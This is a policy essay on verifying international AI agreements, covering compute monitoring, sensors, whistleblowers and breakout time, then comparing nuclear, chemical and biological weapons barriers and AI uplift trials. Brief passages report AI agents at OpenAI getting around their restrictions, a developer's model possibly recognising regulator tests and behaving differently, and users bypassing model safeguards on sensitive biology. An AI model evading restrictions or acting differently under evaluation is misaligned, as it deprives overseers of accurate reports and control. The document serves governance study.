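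These chip security features are not yet good enough to police a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that current versions of confidential computing on AI chips do not cover work that spans several chips, while a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. Individual researchers with small budgets have also broken the security features in leading companies' products several times. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

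Network taps avoid some of this trouble because inspectors can add them to existing data centres. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed one for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device would compute hashes of all the data that passes through it. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, but they could later pick some at random and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility for checking.

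A fairly small sample would be enough. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of its records, the chance that 3,200 random checks would find at least one false record is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96%. The design also gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors, which makes the tap hard to use for spying. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it, and expect that a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. The tap would make it hard to send the results of secret work out of the data centre through the cables, but it would not directly prevent the work. Taps that recorded all the traffic between individual chips would reveal more, but chip companies would have to redesign some of their hardware.

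### What sensors have shown so far

In 2026 several teams tested whether measurements of a chip can reveal what it is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a classifier to identify AI training from the electric current a chip drew, with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached 98% using more than 100 hours of activity readings from the chips themselves. Both classifiers did much worse against some kinds of disguised training that were new to them, and in the second study detection fell to 43% in one case.

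Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current while a chip was idle or answering requests, both of which a hypothetical treaty allowed, and set a system to flag anything that looked different. The system caught all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

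The result is impressive, but it comes from one chip and a very small model. At the same rate per chip, a data centre with 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips, which ought to help, since a large training run should set off thousands of sensors at once. The method also relies on an honest recording of the permitted work, so inspectors would need to supervise the recording closely.

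Sensors are much worse at measuring how much computing a chip has done. The energy an operation uses depends on the kind of arithmetic and where the chip stores the numbers, so the same amount of electricity can power very different amounts of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a power meter could fail to rule out on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, it was 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. With the most additional access, including rerunning the declared work, it fell to 5.9%. A power meter is therefore useful mainly alongside other checks.

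Large-scale monitoring would also require manufacturing many sensors. For precise measurements, inspectors might need one for every AI chip, which means millions of devices. They could use one per server rack if they accepted a larger error. Funding has been small for a project of this size. Baker and colleagues knew of $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of secure monitoring devices, and of another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for monitoring hardware more generally.

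### What people can reveal

The three layers that depend on people need little new technology, and governments could start using them at short notice. Developing a frontier model takes many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as the people who build and maintain the data centres.

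Even if each person is very unlikely to report a violation, the chance that someone will report it grows with the number of people who know. Suppose each of 287 people has a 0.5% chance of reporting in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is 76%. On the same assumptions, a secret project with 30 carefully chosen people would have only a 14% chance of being reported. Detection through such reports will probably become less likely as AI takes over more of the research and programming, because a project will need fewer people.

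A government can also threaten its own citizens. Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, so that a potential whistleblower would not have to find a way to make contact. Interviews might also draw information from people who never meant to reveal anything, since a large group will find it hard to tell the same false story. But it is unclear how often either method would work against a determined state.

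National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But other countries can't easily check the agencies' evidence, and an accused government can dismiss it as a rival's invention.

### Using access to replace missing technology

Many of the technical methods need years of development, and governments may want a treaty sooner. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Their estimates of how long each option would take are rough and date from November 2024.

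| Task | With more access | With better technology |
|---|---|---|
| Find out where chips are | Inspectors visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras (less than a year) | Chips report their own location (two to four years) |
| Find out what chips are doing | Inspectors read the code (no new technology) | A secure processor beside each chip monitors it (one to three years) |
| Prevent large training runs | Inspectors check limits on the connections between groups of chips (less than a year) | Manufacturers make chips that can run models but not train them (at least two years) |

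The limits on connections rely on the fact that thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data when training a model, while a much smaller group can run the model to answer text questions. A treaty could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check this by examining the cables and networking equipment, without seeing any code. However, the limits might interfere with legitimate work on images and video, and they would be less effective if developers found ways to train models with less communication.

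Inspectors may need to see code only briefly. Scher and Thiergart suggested that inspectors could watch a data centre run an approved program, record its power use, and then check only that later power use matched the record. Kimpson tested this two years later. To protect secrets, the inspectors could live at the site for a while, with limited communication home. If AI was developing quickly, what they had learned might be out of date within months or a couple of years.

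Another method is to rerun small, randomly chosen parts of the declared work and check whether the results match. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version for customers who want to check how an AI provider has fine-tuned or run a model. The results need to match only approximately, because different machines round numbers differently. Two rival states would need a computing centre that both trusted not to leak the model or falsify the result, and Scher and Thiergart think it might take years of cooperation to build one.

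Giving inspectors more access makes an early treaty technically possible but harder to negotiate. Governments that distrust each other have the greatest need for verification, but they may also be the least willing to let a rival's inspectors read their code.

### How large a violation inspectors could miss

The size of a training run largely determines how hard it is to hide. Take a run of 10²⁶ operations that lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run needs

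10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

A training run on about 32,000 chips draws about 45 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. A run a hundred times smaller needs about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt.

Satellites can usually find larger sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that physical detection mostly works down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, largely because data centres of that size have distinctive cooling equipment. Below that size, they look more and more like ordinary commercial buildings. One study the paper cites estimates that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could investigate every site above 10 megawatts, but could hardly investigate all the thousands of smaller ones.

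This assumes that nobody is trying to hide the data centre. If a state is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, a range that includes the 32,000-chip example. They add that the 10-megawatt figure is based on one piece of public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Sales records can narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for about 31 simultaneous runs like the example. Most of these chips are probably not part of any secret project, but inspectors could not be sure of this when a treaty began.

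New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart therefore want inspectors to track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret buildings. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the main problem is existing chips.

A declared data centre can also be so large that a small error in its accounts matters. Suppose inspectors can account for 99% of the work done by a cluster of 100,000 chips. The remaining 1% equals the work of 1,000 chips, which over a year comes to

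1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

A gap of 5.9%, the best result in the study of power meters, would allow about 7.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. Honest operators would have gaps too, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run that needs 10²⁵ operations on paper may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. Plutonium plants present a similar difficulty, since a 1% error in a large flow can exceed the amount needed for a bomb.

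Whether such a gap is acceptable depends on the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements that would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. To enforce the lowest limit at the 100,000-chip cluster for a year, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.08% of its work. With the highest limit, they could lose track of three-quarters of the work without missing a violation. That untracked work would be enough for the cluster's owner to secretly train a model with more than nine times the 10²⁶ operations at which California's law applies.

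### How likely detection has to be

Inspectors do not need to catch every violation to deter them. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats and nobody finds out, and loses L if it is caught. With a probability p of detection, cheating is a bad bet if

(1 − p) × G < p × L, which means that p > G ÷ (G + L).

If a state would gain 1 from undetected cheating and lose 4 if caught, a detection chance above 20% is enough to deter it. If it would gain 9 and lose 1, the chance has to be above 90%. Nuclear and AI treaties could both face the second situation, because a state might expect a decisive military advantage from cheating and only mild sanctions if caught.

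Several mediocre layers of verification can together provide a high chance of detection. If five layers each had a 40% chance of detecting a violation and worked independently, at least one would succeed 92% of the time. Real layers will share weaknesses. For example, a government that can intimidate whistleblowers can probably also tell employees what to say in interviews. But tampering with chips or sensors requires accomplices, which gives whistleblowers and spies more to discover.

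Governments can also increase the penalty. Raising the loss from 1 to 9 in the second case lowers the required chance of detection from 90% to 50%. A credible threat of severe sanctions might therefore improve compliance as much as years of work on better sensors, though North Korea's example suggests that governments find such threats hard to carry out.

### Why detection gets harder over time

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of estimates from three to 60. Starting from the 32,000-chip example, these rates imply very different amounts of time before the same capability becomes hard to detect:

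| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until 10,000 chips are enough | Time until 320 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 20 months | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 13 months | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 3 months | 1.1 years |

A treaty could lower its compute limit as dangerous models take less compute to train, but inspectors would then have to watch many more sites. *The Closing Window* warns that controls based on compute would probably become infeasible eventually, for instance if somebody could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip.

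More efficient chips add to the problem. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the amount of computing chips can do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the 45-megawatt run would need only about 11 megawatts after three years, even with no improvement in training methods.

Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over several sites. Google has trained Gemini models across multiple data centres. This weakens any system that relies on finding one enormous building, because a site with 5,000 H100 chips draws only about 6 megawatts. It is less of a problem if inspectors track the chips themselves, but smuggling undermines that approach because inspectors lose track of chips that disappear on the way to customers. Chip tracking would therefore need the cooperation of sellers and customs officials in many countries, including some with no large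 data centres.

Theft of a model's weights is harder to deal with, because the thief does not have to train anything. Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it, and the number is falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that better algorithms alone cut the price of running open-weight models at a fixed level of performance by a factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. Scher and Thiergart think keeping a model's weights inside a few closely guarded data centres may be the only way to monitor how people use it. They also say security good enough to stop the most capable governments could take many years to build.

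Development of the most advanced models will probably stay detectable for longer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a state that wants the world's most capable model still needs an enormous data centre. Baker and colleagues accept that verification cannot permanently prevent a particular capability from spreading. They think inspectors could use it to monitor the newest capabilities and give other people time to prepare defences. This aim is more modest than a permanent ban, but inspectors are much more likely to achieve it.

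More capable AI could eventually undermine even these plans. Scher and Thiergart warn that today's methods are not designed to withstand AI systems that can search for weaknesses with the effort of thousands of experts. Inspectors could use such systems too, but many of their hardware devices would take years to replace.

### When detection comes too late

Breakout time for AI is the time a state needs to produce a forbidden model once it stops complying. Inspectors have to detect the violation, confirm it and persuade governments to act within that time. Suppose a forbidden training run takes 90 days and sensors raise an alarm on the first day. If inspectors then need two weeks to confirm the violation and governments need two months to agree on a response, about 15 days of the run remain. If inspectors instead relied on one visit a year on a random date, they would have only about a one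 in four chance of arriving during the run.

Once training ends, shutting down the data centre would limit how many copies of the model the state could run but would no longer remove the capability. Governments had 13 years to stop North Korea from building a nuclear bomb and failed, and with AI they might have less than three months to detect a violation and stop it.

Breakout time could also shrink while a treaty is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the progress from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts, assuming that compute doubles every six months and that better models speed up research. In this model, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. If a treaty froze capabilities at the halfway point, each country would begin the freeze about three months away from AI that outperforms top human experts.

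If the countries kept adding chips at the same rate during a one-year freeze, their research capacity in this model would double. A country that then broke the agreement would need only about seven weeks. The exact numbers depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up research. It is more certain that inspectors would get less warning each year under a freeze that limits training but lets countries keep accumulating chips.

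Negotiators could save time by agreeing in advance on the first response to an alarm. For example, a state might have to switch off the chips concerned until it had explained the alarm. Baker and colleagues include temporary shutdowns among the possible responses to ambiguous evidence, after requests for clarification and closer investigation. An automatic shutdown would be expensive if sensors often gave false alarms, and a rival might try to provoke one, so the sensors' reliability matters as much as their speed.

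### Violators who need customers

A national approval regime can detect unapproved releases more easily, because a company that releases a model usually wants customers and so has to advertise it, take payments and give strangers access. The regulator can find the violation by opening an account, and competitors who waited for approval have a good reason to report it. Publishing a model's weights without approval is just as easy to detect.

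It is harder to tell whether the model on sale is the one the regulator approved. Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest developer might recognise a regulator's tests and respond to them differently. They also point out that examining public products reveals nothing about models used only in private, for instance in unsafe research or cyberattacks. If a company uses an unapproved model only to speed up its own research, there are no customers who could notice and report it.

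For internal use, an approval regime therefore needs many of the same methods as an international inspectorate, including records of computing use and protection for whistleblowers. But a national regulator can have the power to enter buildings, demand documents and prosecute people who lie. Scher and Thiergart also expect companies to be more law-abiding than governments, less capable of deception, and more likely to have whistleblowers.

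An honest company may still miss something, as OpenAI did for nearly two weeks when its agents got around its restrictions. A regulator that relied on the company's reports could not have learned of the incident sooner, so it would need either its own access to the monitoring data or a rule requiring companies to monitor their internal models much more closely.

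## What stands between knowledge and a weapon: nuclear, chemical and biological

How easily an outsider can detect a weapons programme depends largely on what its builders find difficult. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, written for the US Congress in 1993, concluded from this that governments can slow the spread of a weapon by controlling the steps that take a long time or that few people can manage without help. Steps that need only common equipment and published knowledge are poor targets for control, because too many people carry them out for innocent reasons.

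### Three weapons compared

The office's comparison, together with later histories, gives roughly this picture:

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few states can make | Many ingredients have large civilian markets, though some are harder to buy | Dangerous microbes occur in nature, and a small amount can multiply |
| Equipment | Large plants, often with specialised machinery | Mostly ordinary chemical equipment | Mostly ordinary laboratory and pharmaceutical equipment |
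| Know-how learned by practice | Many kinds of engineering at once | Moderate, and trained chemists have much of it | High, because living organisms are hard to handle |
| People | Hundreds or thousands | A small team for small amounts, a factory workforce for an arsenal | Possibly a few, if they have the right skills |
| Delivery | Accuracy matters little, because one bomb destroys so much | Difficult, because the harm depends on how much reaches people | Difficult to control or predict |
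| Cost in 1993 | About $200 million for one bomb a year | Tens of millions of dollars for a military arsenal | Possibly under $10 million for a large arsenal |
| What an outsider can see | Distinctive plants | Few clear signs from outside the factory | Very little that differs from medical research |

A state that wants a nuclear bomb has to build an industry to make the material or find somebody who will sell it. The office's $200 million estimate was for the cheapest route, pursued openly. It thought a larger secret programme could cost 10 to 50 times as much and still fail. An industry of that size is hard to hide, and an undeclared plant for nuclear material is itself strong evidence of a violation. But such a programme can still escape detection, as a large part of Iraq's did when Western intelligence agencies missed it before the 1991 war.

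Finding a chemical plant is much weaker evidence of a weapons programme. Manufacturers use many of the same ingredients and machines for pesticides and medicines, and the office estimated that civilian chemical plants outnumbered nuclear facilities by hundreds to one. The hard part of building a chemical arsenal is making enough, since an army would need hundreds of tons and a reliable way to deliver them. But a chemical programme that produces only a tenth of what it planned still has some weapons, unlike a nuclear programme that stops just short of a bomb.

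Biological weapons don't require scarce material, and a few kilograms can matter militarily. Early research on a weapon uses the same techniques as research on a vaccine, so an inspector inside the laboratory might not be able to tell them apart. The office therefore particularly emphasized learning about secret programmes from people such as agents, defectors and whistleblowers. Amateurs mainly lack skill with living organisms, which people learn mostly by working with them.

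### A bomb design from open publications

In the 1960s, American officials worried about the "Nth country", whichever state would get the bomb next. To test how far public knowledge could take such a country, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using only unclassified publications. They began in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of this Nth Country Experiment, reports that the physicists could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that an expert's facial expression would not give anything away.

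Dobson and Selden finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. They later learned that their bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

Their report also estimated that a reactor and processing plants to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. Producing the material would therefore have taken roughly a hundred times as many people as designing the weapon.

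Nobody built the bomb, and the designers were unusually able. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also thought people overestimated how much of the bomb's secret a few pieces of paper could convey, since understanding is much harder to transfer.

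The US government still withholds most of the technical content, which is sensible because a good design saves time. But even in the 1960s, a state with a few excellent physicists could probably have designed a weapon on its own. It would then have faced the much bigger job of producing plutonium, so the IAEA is right to concentrate on nuclear material.

### Aum Shinrikyo

In the 1990s the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to acquire chemical and biological weapons and hoped to build nuclear ones. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and some two dozen properties, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Its nuclear effort got little further than buying land in Australia to look for uranium.

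The cult's biological programme failed completely. Between 1990 and 1993 members released large quantities of what they hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo, and apparently harmed nobody. Some of them accidentally exposed themselves and stayed well. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous strain of either microbe, and would probably have failed at a later stage even if it had.

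The cult's chemists did better. They made the nerve agent sarin, which members released in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (Global Security Newswire, 2011). *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) puts the toll in Tokyo at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. The Tokyo attack was terrible, but it fell far short of the cult's aim of bringing about the end of the world, and a conventional bomb on a crowded train can kill more people.

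Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whose team interviewed cult members, attributed the difference between the cult's chemical and biological programmes mainly to practical skill. A trained chemist can "follow the recipe", he said, while a biologist needs "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". The cult's chief biologist, Seiichi Endo, was a virologist who knew much less about bacteria, so even expertise in a neighbouring field was not enough.

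Aum was one strange group, and it would be unwise to conclude too much from its failure. Bleek blames that failure as much on bungling as on the difficulty of the task, and a more careful group might succeed. On the other hand, *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior public figures responded to the events of the 1990s by predicting a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years, and no attack on that scale followed in that time.

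The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had sent them, but he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, one trained insider killed people with a biological weapon, which the wealthy cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried and failed to do.

Outsiders had chances to notice what Aum was doing. In 1990 police arrested three of its leaders over a land purchase, and the cult dismantled its weapons facilities because it feared a raid. In 1993 neighbours of a cult building complained of a foul smell and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. International inspectors, who mostly check what governments declare, would have had little reason to visit a religious group.

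### Which barriers AI could lower

An AI model can explain a published paper or suggest why an experiment failed, but it cannot supply plutonium. Its effect on the danger therefore depends on how much of the difficulty lies in know-how. Suppose an attacker has to obtain the material, master the know-how and deliver the weapon. With invented odds for each step, the chance of success is

nuclear: 0.1% × 50% × 80% = 0.04%

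biological: 50% × 5% × 20% = 0.5%

If AI guaranteed the know-how, the nuclear attacker's chance would only double, to 0.08%, while the biological attacker's would rise twentyfold, to 10%. Chemical weapons probably fall in between, because a model could help a badly trained group but could not supply it with large amounts of controlled ingredients.

The effect also depends on who uses the AI. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone attackers mainly gain information and still lack expertise and the ability to do the physical work. An organised group can pool skills and do more harm with the same information, while an insider may be able to get around checks that would stop anyone else. States gain less in relative terms because they already have experts, but a small improvement to a programme with specialists and advanced laboratories could matter more than a large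 improvement to an amateur's plan. The low estimate for nuclear weapons therefore applies best to groups with no chance of getting the material.

The biological estimate assumes that a model can teach practical skill. But laboratory work might be like riding a bicycle, which people learn by doing, with only a little help from better instructions.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, had eight weeks in a real laboratory to work alone on five tasks. Together the tasks resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in.

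Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions, and everyone received four hours of training in using AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

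Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group, who worked without AI (6.6%). On the task of growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked at a higher rate. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

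So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

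The participants' habits may explain why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show careful handling. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photo of their work for a model to examine. The AI group's confidence in AI fell over the eight weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

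Five people finished the core tasks without AI, so practical skill is a high barrier but not an absolute one, at least in these conditions. The researchers provided the laboratory and ingredients, and split the work into separate, sometimes simplified tasks. An attacker would have to set everything up in secret and join the steps together.

The trial's models are also old. They included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5, and the companies have released much more capable models since. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), notes that four new frontier models came out during the study. The study cost $1.9 million, and four people worked on it for more than a year.

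An approval regime could hardly require a new trial of this kind before every release. The organiser suggests running one about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. That is reasonable for a model that stays on its developer's computers, since the company can tighten its safeguards if a trial goes badly. It would not work for a model with published weights, because people would already have downloaded it by then.

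The result surprised many experts. In a companion survey, specialists and skilled forecasters had on average expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that forecasters associated a fivefold benefit from AI in future trials with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, so they evidently expected other barriers to block much of the effect.

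### Larger effects on a screen

AI helps much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts had also tried. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

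Averaging this fourfold gain with the 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory would be a mistake. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing estimates from such different studies, and these two concern different barriers. Zhang and colleagues measured help with knowledge and problem-solving, which AI supplies well, while Hong and colleagues also measured whether people could carry out the work.

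The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so many users weren't getting the models' full benefit. Some of that gap could close as people gain experience. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), frontier models score about 52% on a test of practical virology questions and experts about 22%, but a novice using a model still has to know what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong.

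In a trial Anthropic ran in 2026, biologists with PhDs wrote considerably better plans with AI than with the internet alone, although none was fully workable. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a harmless laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments. A large laboratory trial with experts would be more informative than either but much harder to organise, and nobody appears to have published one.

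Some developers now ask how much a new model would add to what people can already get. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which 20 people had five hours to plan the recreation of a historical pandemic virus, using either the new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3, without knowing which. As with the jailbreak of Fable, a regulator would want to know whether an existing model gave the same help. But with only 20 participants, one unusually good plan can change the average, and writing a plan does not test laboratory skill.

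### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic has to make decisions about its models before such questions are settled, and it uses two thresholds. *CB Threat Models* summarises the lower one, CB-1, as covering models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, acquire and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons.

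Anthropic changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new test is whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test looks harder for a model to meet. An approval law could not sensibly let the company it regulates decide on such a change.

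In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one, CB-2. It called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It treated Opus 5 the same way in July, and in September it decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 either. In an outside review of the September decision, MCNAIR noted that the decision depended on tests that need a lot of human work, and said that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May.

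These judgements are consistent with the trial of 153 novices, because Anthropic was assessing models about a year newer and can treat a model as dangerous without proof that a novice would succeed with it. METR recommends much the same approach in its account of the trial, because safeguards take months to develop and companies need them ready before a trial shows an urgent need.

Precautions can also block legitimate scientists' work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's blocks on biology questions by about 85% because they were stopping too much harmless work, but kept the restrictions on virology and toxicology. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Protection from a model like this depends on the software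 around the weights as well as the weights themselves, and a thief could take the weights without that software.

### AI on the same scale

AI is also something that governments may want to control in its own right, and it looks very different before and after training:

| | Training a frontier model | Copying and running its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Tens of thousands of advanced chips, plus data | A file |
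| Equipment | Data centres that draw tens of megawatts | A few storage drives, and about a dozen chips to run one copy |
| Know-how learned by practice | High | Low |
| People | Hundreds | One or a few |
| Delivery | The developer offers access or publishes the weights | An internet connection |
| Cost | Often hundreds of millions of dollars | Almost nothing to copy, and a few hundred thousand dollars for the chips |
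| What an outsider can see | Large buildings, electricity use and chip purchases | Very little |

Training resembles the production of plutonium in its scale, cost and visibility. Training the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take 25,000 chips about 90 days. At two bytes per parameter, the finished model is an 800-gigabyte file, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in about 11 minutes. Ten H100 chips have enough memory to hold it, and a few more would provide working space.

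Once a model is trained, biology is the closer comparison, because both a microbe and a model can multiply from a single sample. A model is easier to copy, though, because keeping a microbe alive and growing it takes skill that Aum's members lacked, while copying a file takes no skill and every copy is identical. James Frank's point about the bomb does not apply either, because a thief who steals a blueprint must still build the weapon, whereas stolen weights are already the working product.

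Theft is a more serious problem for AI than for nuclear weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1993 that buying stolen bomb material could be many times cheaper than producing it, but an inspector may notice that plutonium is missing. Copying a model leaves all the owner's files in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

A terrorist group with a stolen model would still need material, laboratory skill and a means of delivery to make a biological weapon. Laboratory skill may be the barrier that AI changes most. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for models connected to tools that automate laboratory work. Practical skill has been a useful barrier partly because each person has to learn it separately. If a model could do the work through such tools, anyone with a copy and access to the equipment would have the skill too.

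## What the chemical and biological weapons treaties show about inspection

The chemical and biological weapons treaties are a better test than nuclear inspection of whether inspection works on something with many legitimate users. Factories and hospitals use toxic chemicals and microbes every day, while few civilians handle the materials that nuclear inspectors look for. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), but the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has never had one.

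### How the chemical treaty ranks chemicals

Under the chemical treaty, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in amounts that fit that purpose. This definition covers poisons not yet invented. But inspectors could not check every chemical, so the negotiators also sorted the most relevant ones into three lists, called schedules, by danger and civilian use. A fourth category covers large plants that make other organic chemicals.

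| Group | Examples | Civilian use | Yearly amount a plant must declare | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Almost none; a country may hold one tonne at most | Generally above 100 grams | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and inks | Limited | Above 1 tonne for most ingredients | Above 10 tonnes for most ingredients |
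| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large, for example in plastics | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | Very large | Above 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes |

The limit in the last row is lower because a plant equipped to safely handle elements such as phosphorus and fluorine, both found in sarin, would be easier to convert to making chemical weapons. Most AI laws rely on one or two compute thresholds, which is like setting the same tonnage limit for all chemicals, however dangerous they are.

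Companies report to a national authority, which sends the figures to the OPCW. Inspectors then visit some of the plants to check the declarations and confirm that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice. Schedule 3 plants and those in the fourth group get five days, and visits to them normally last no more than 24 hours.

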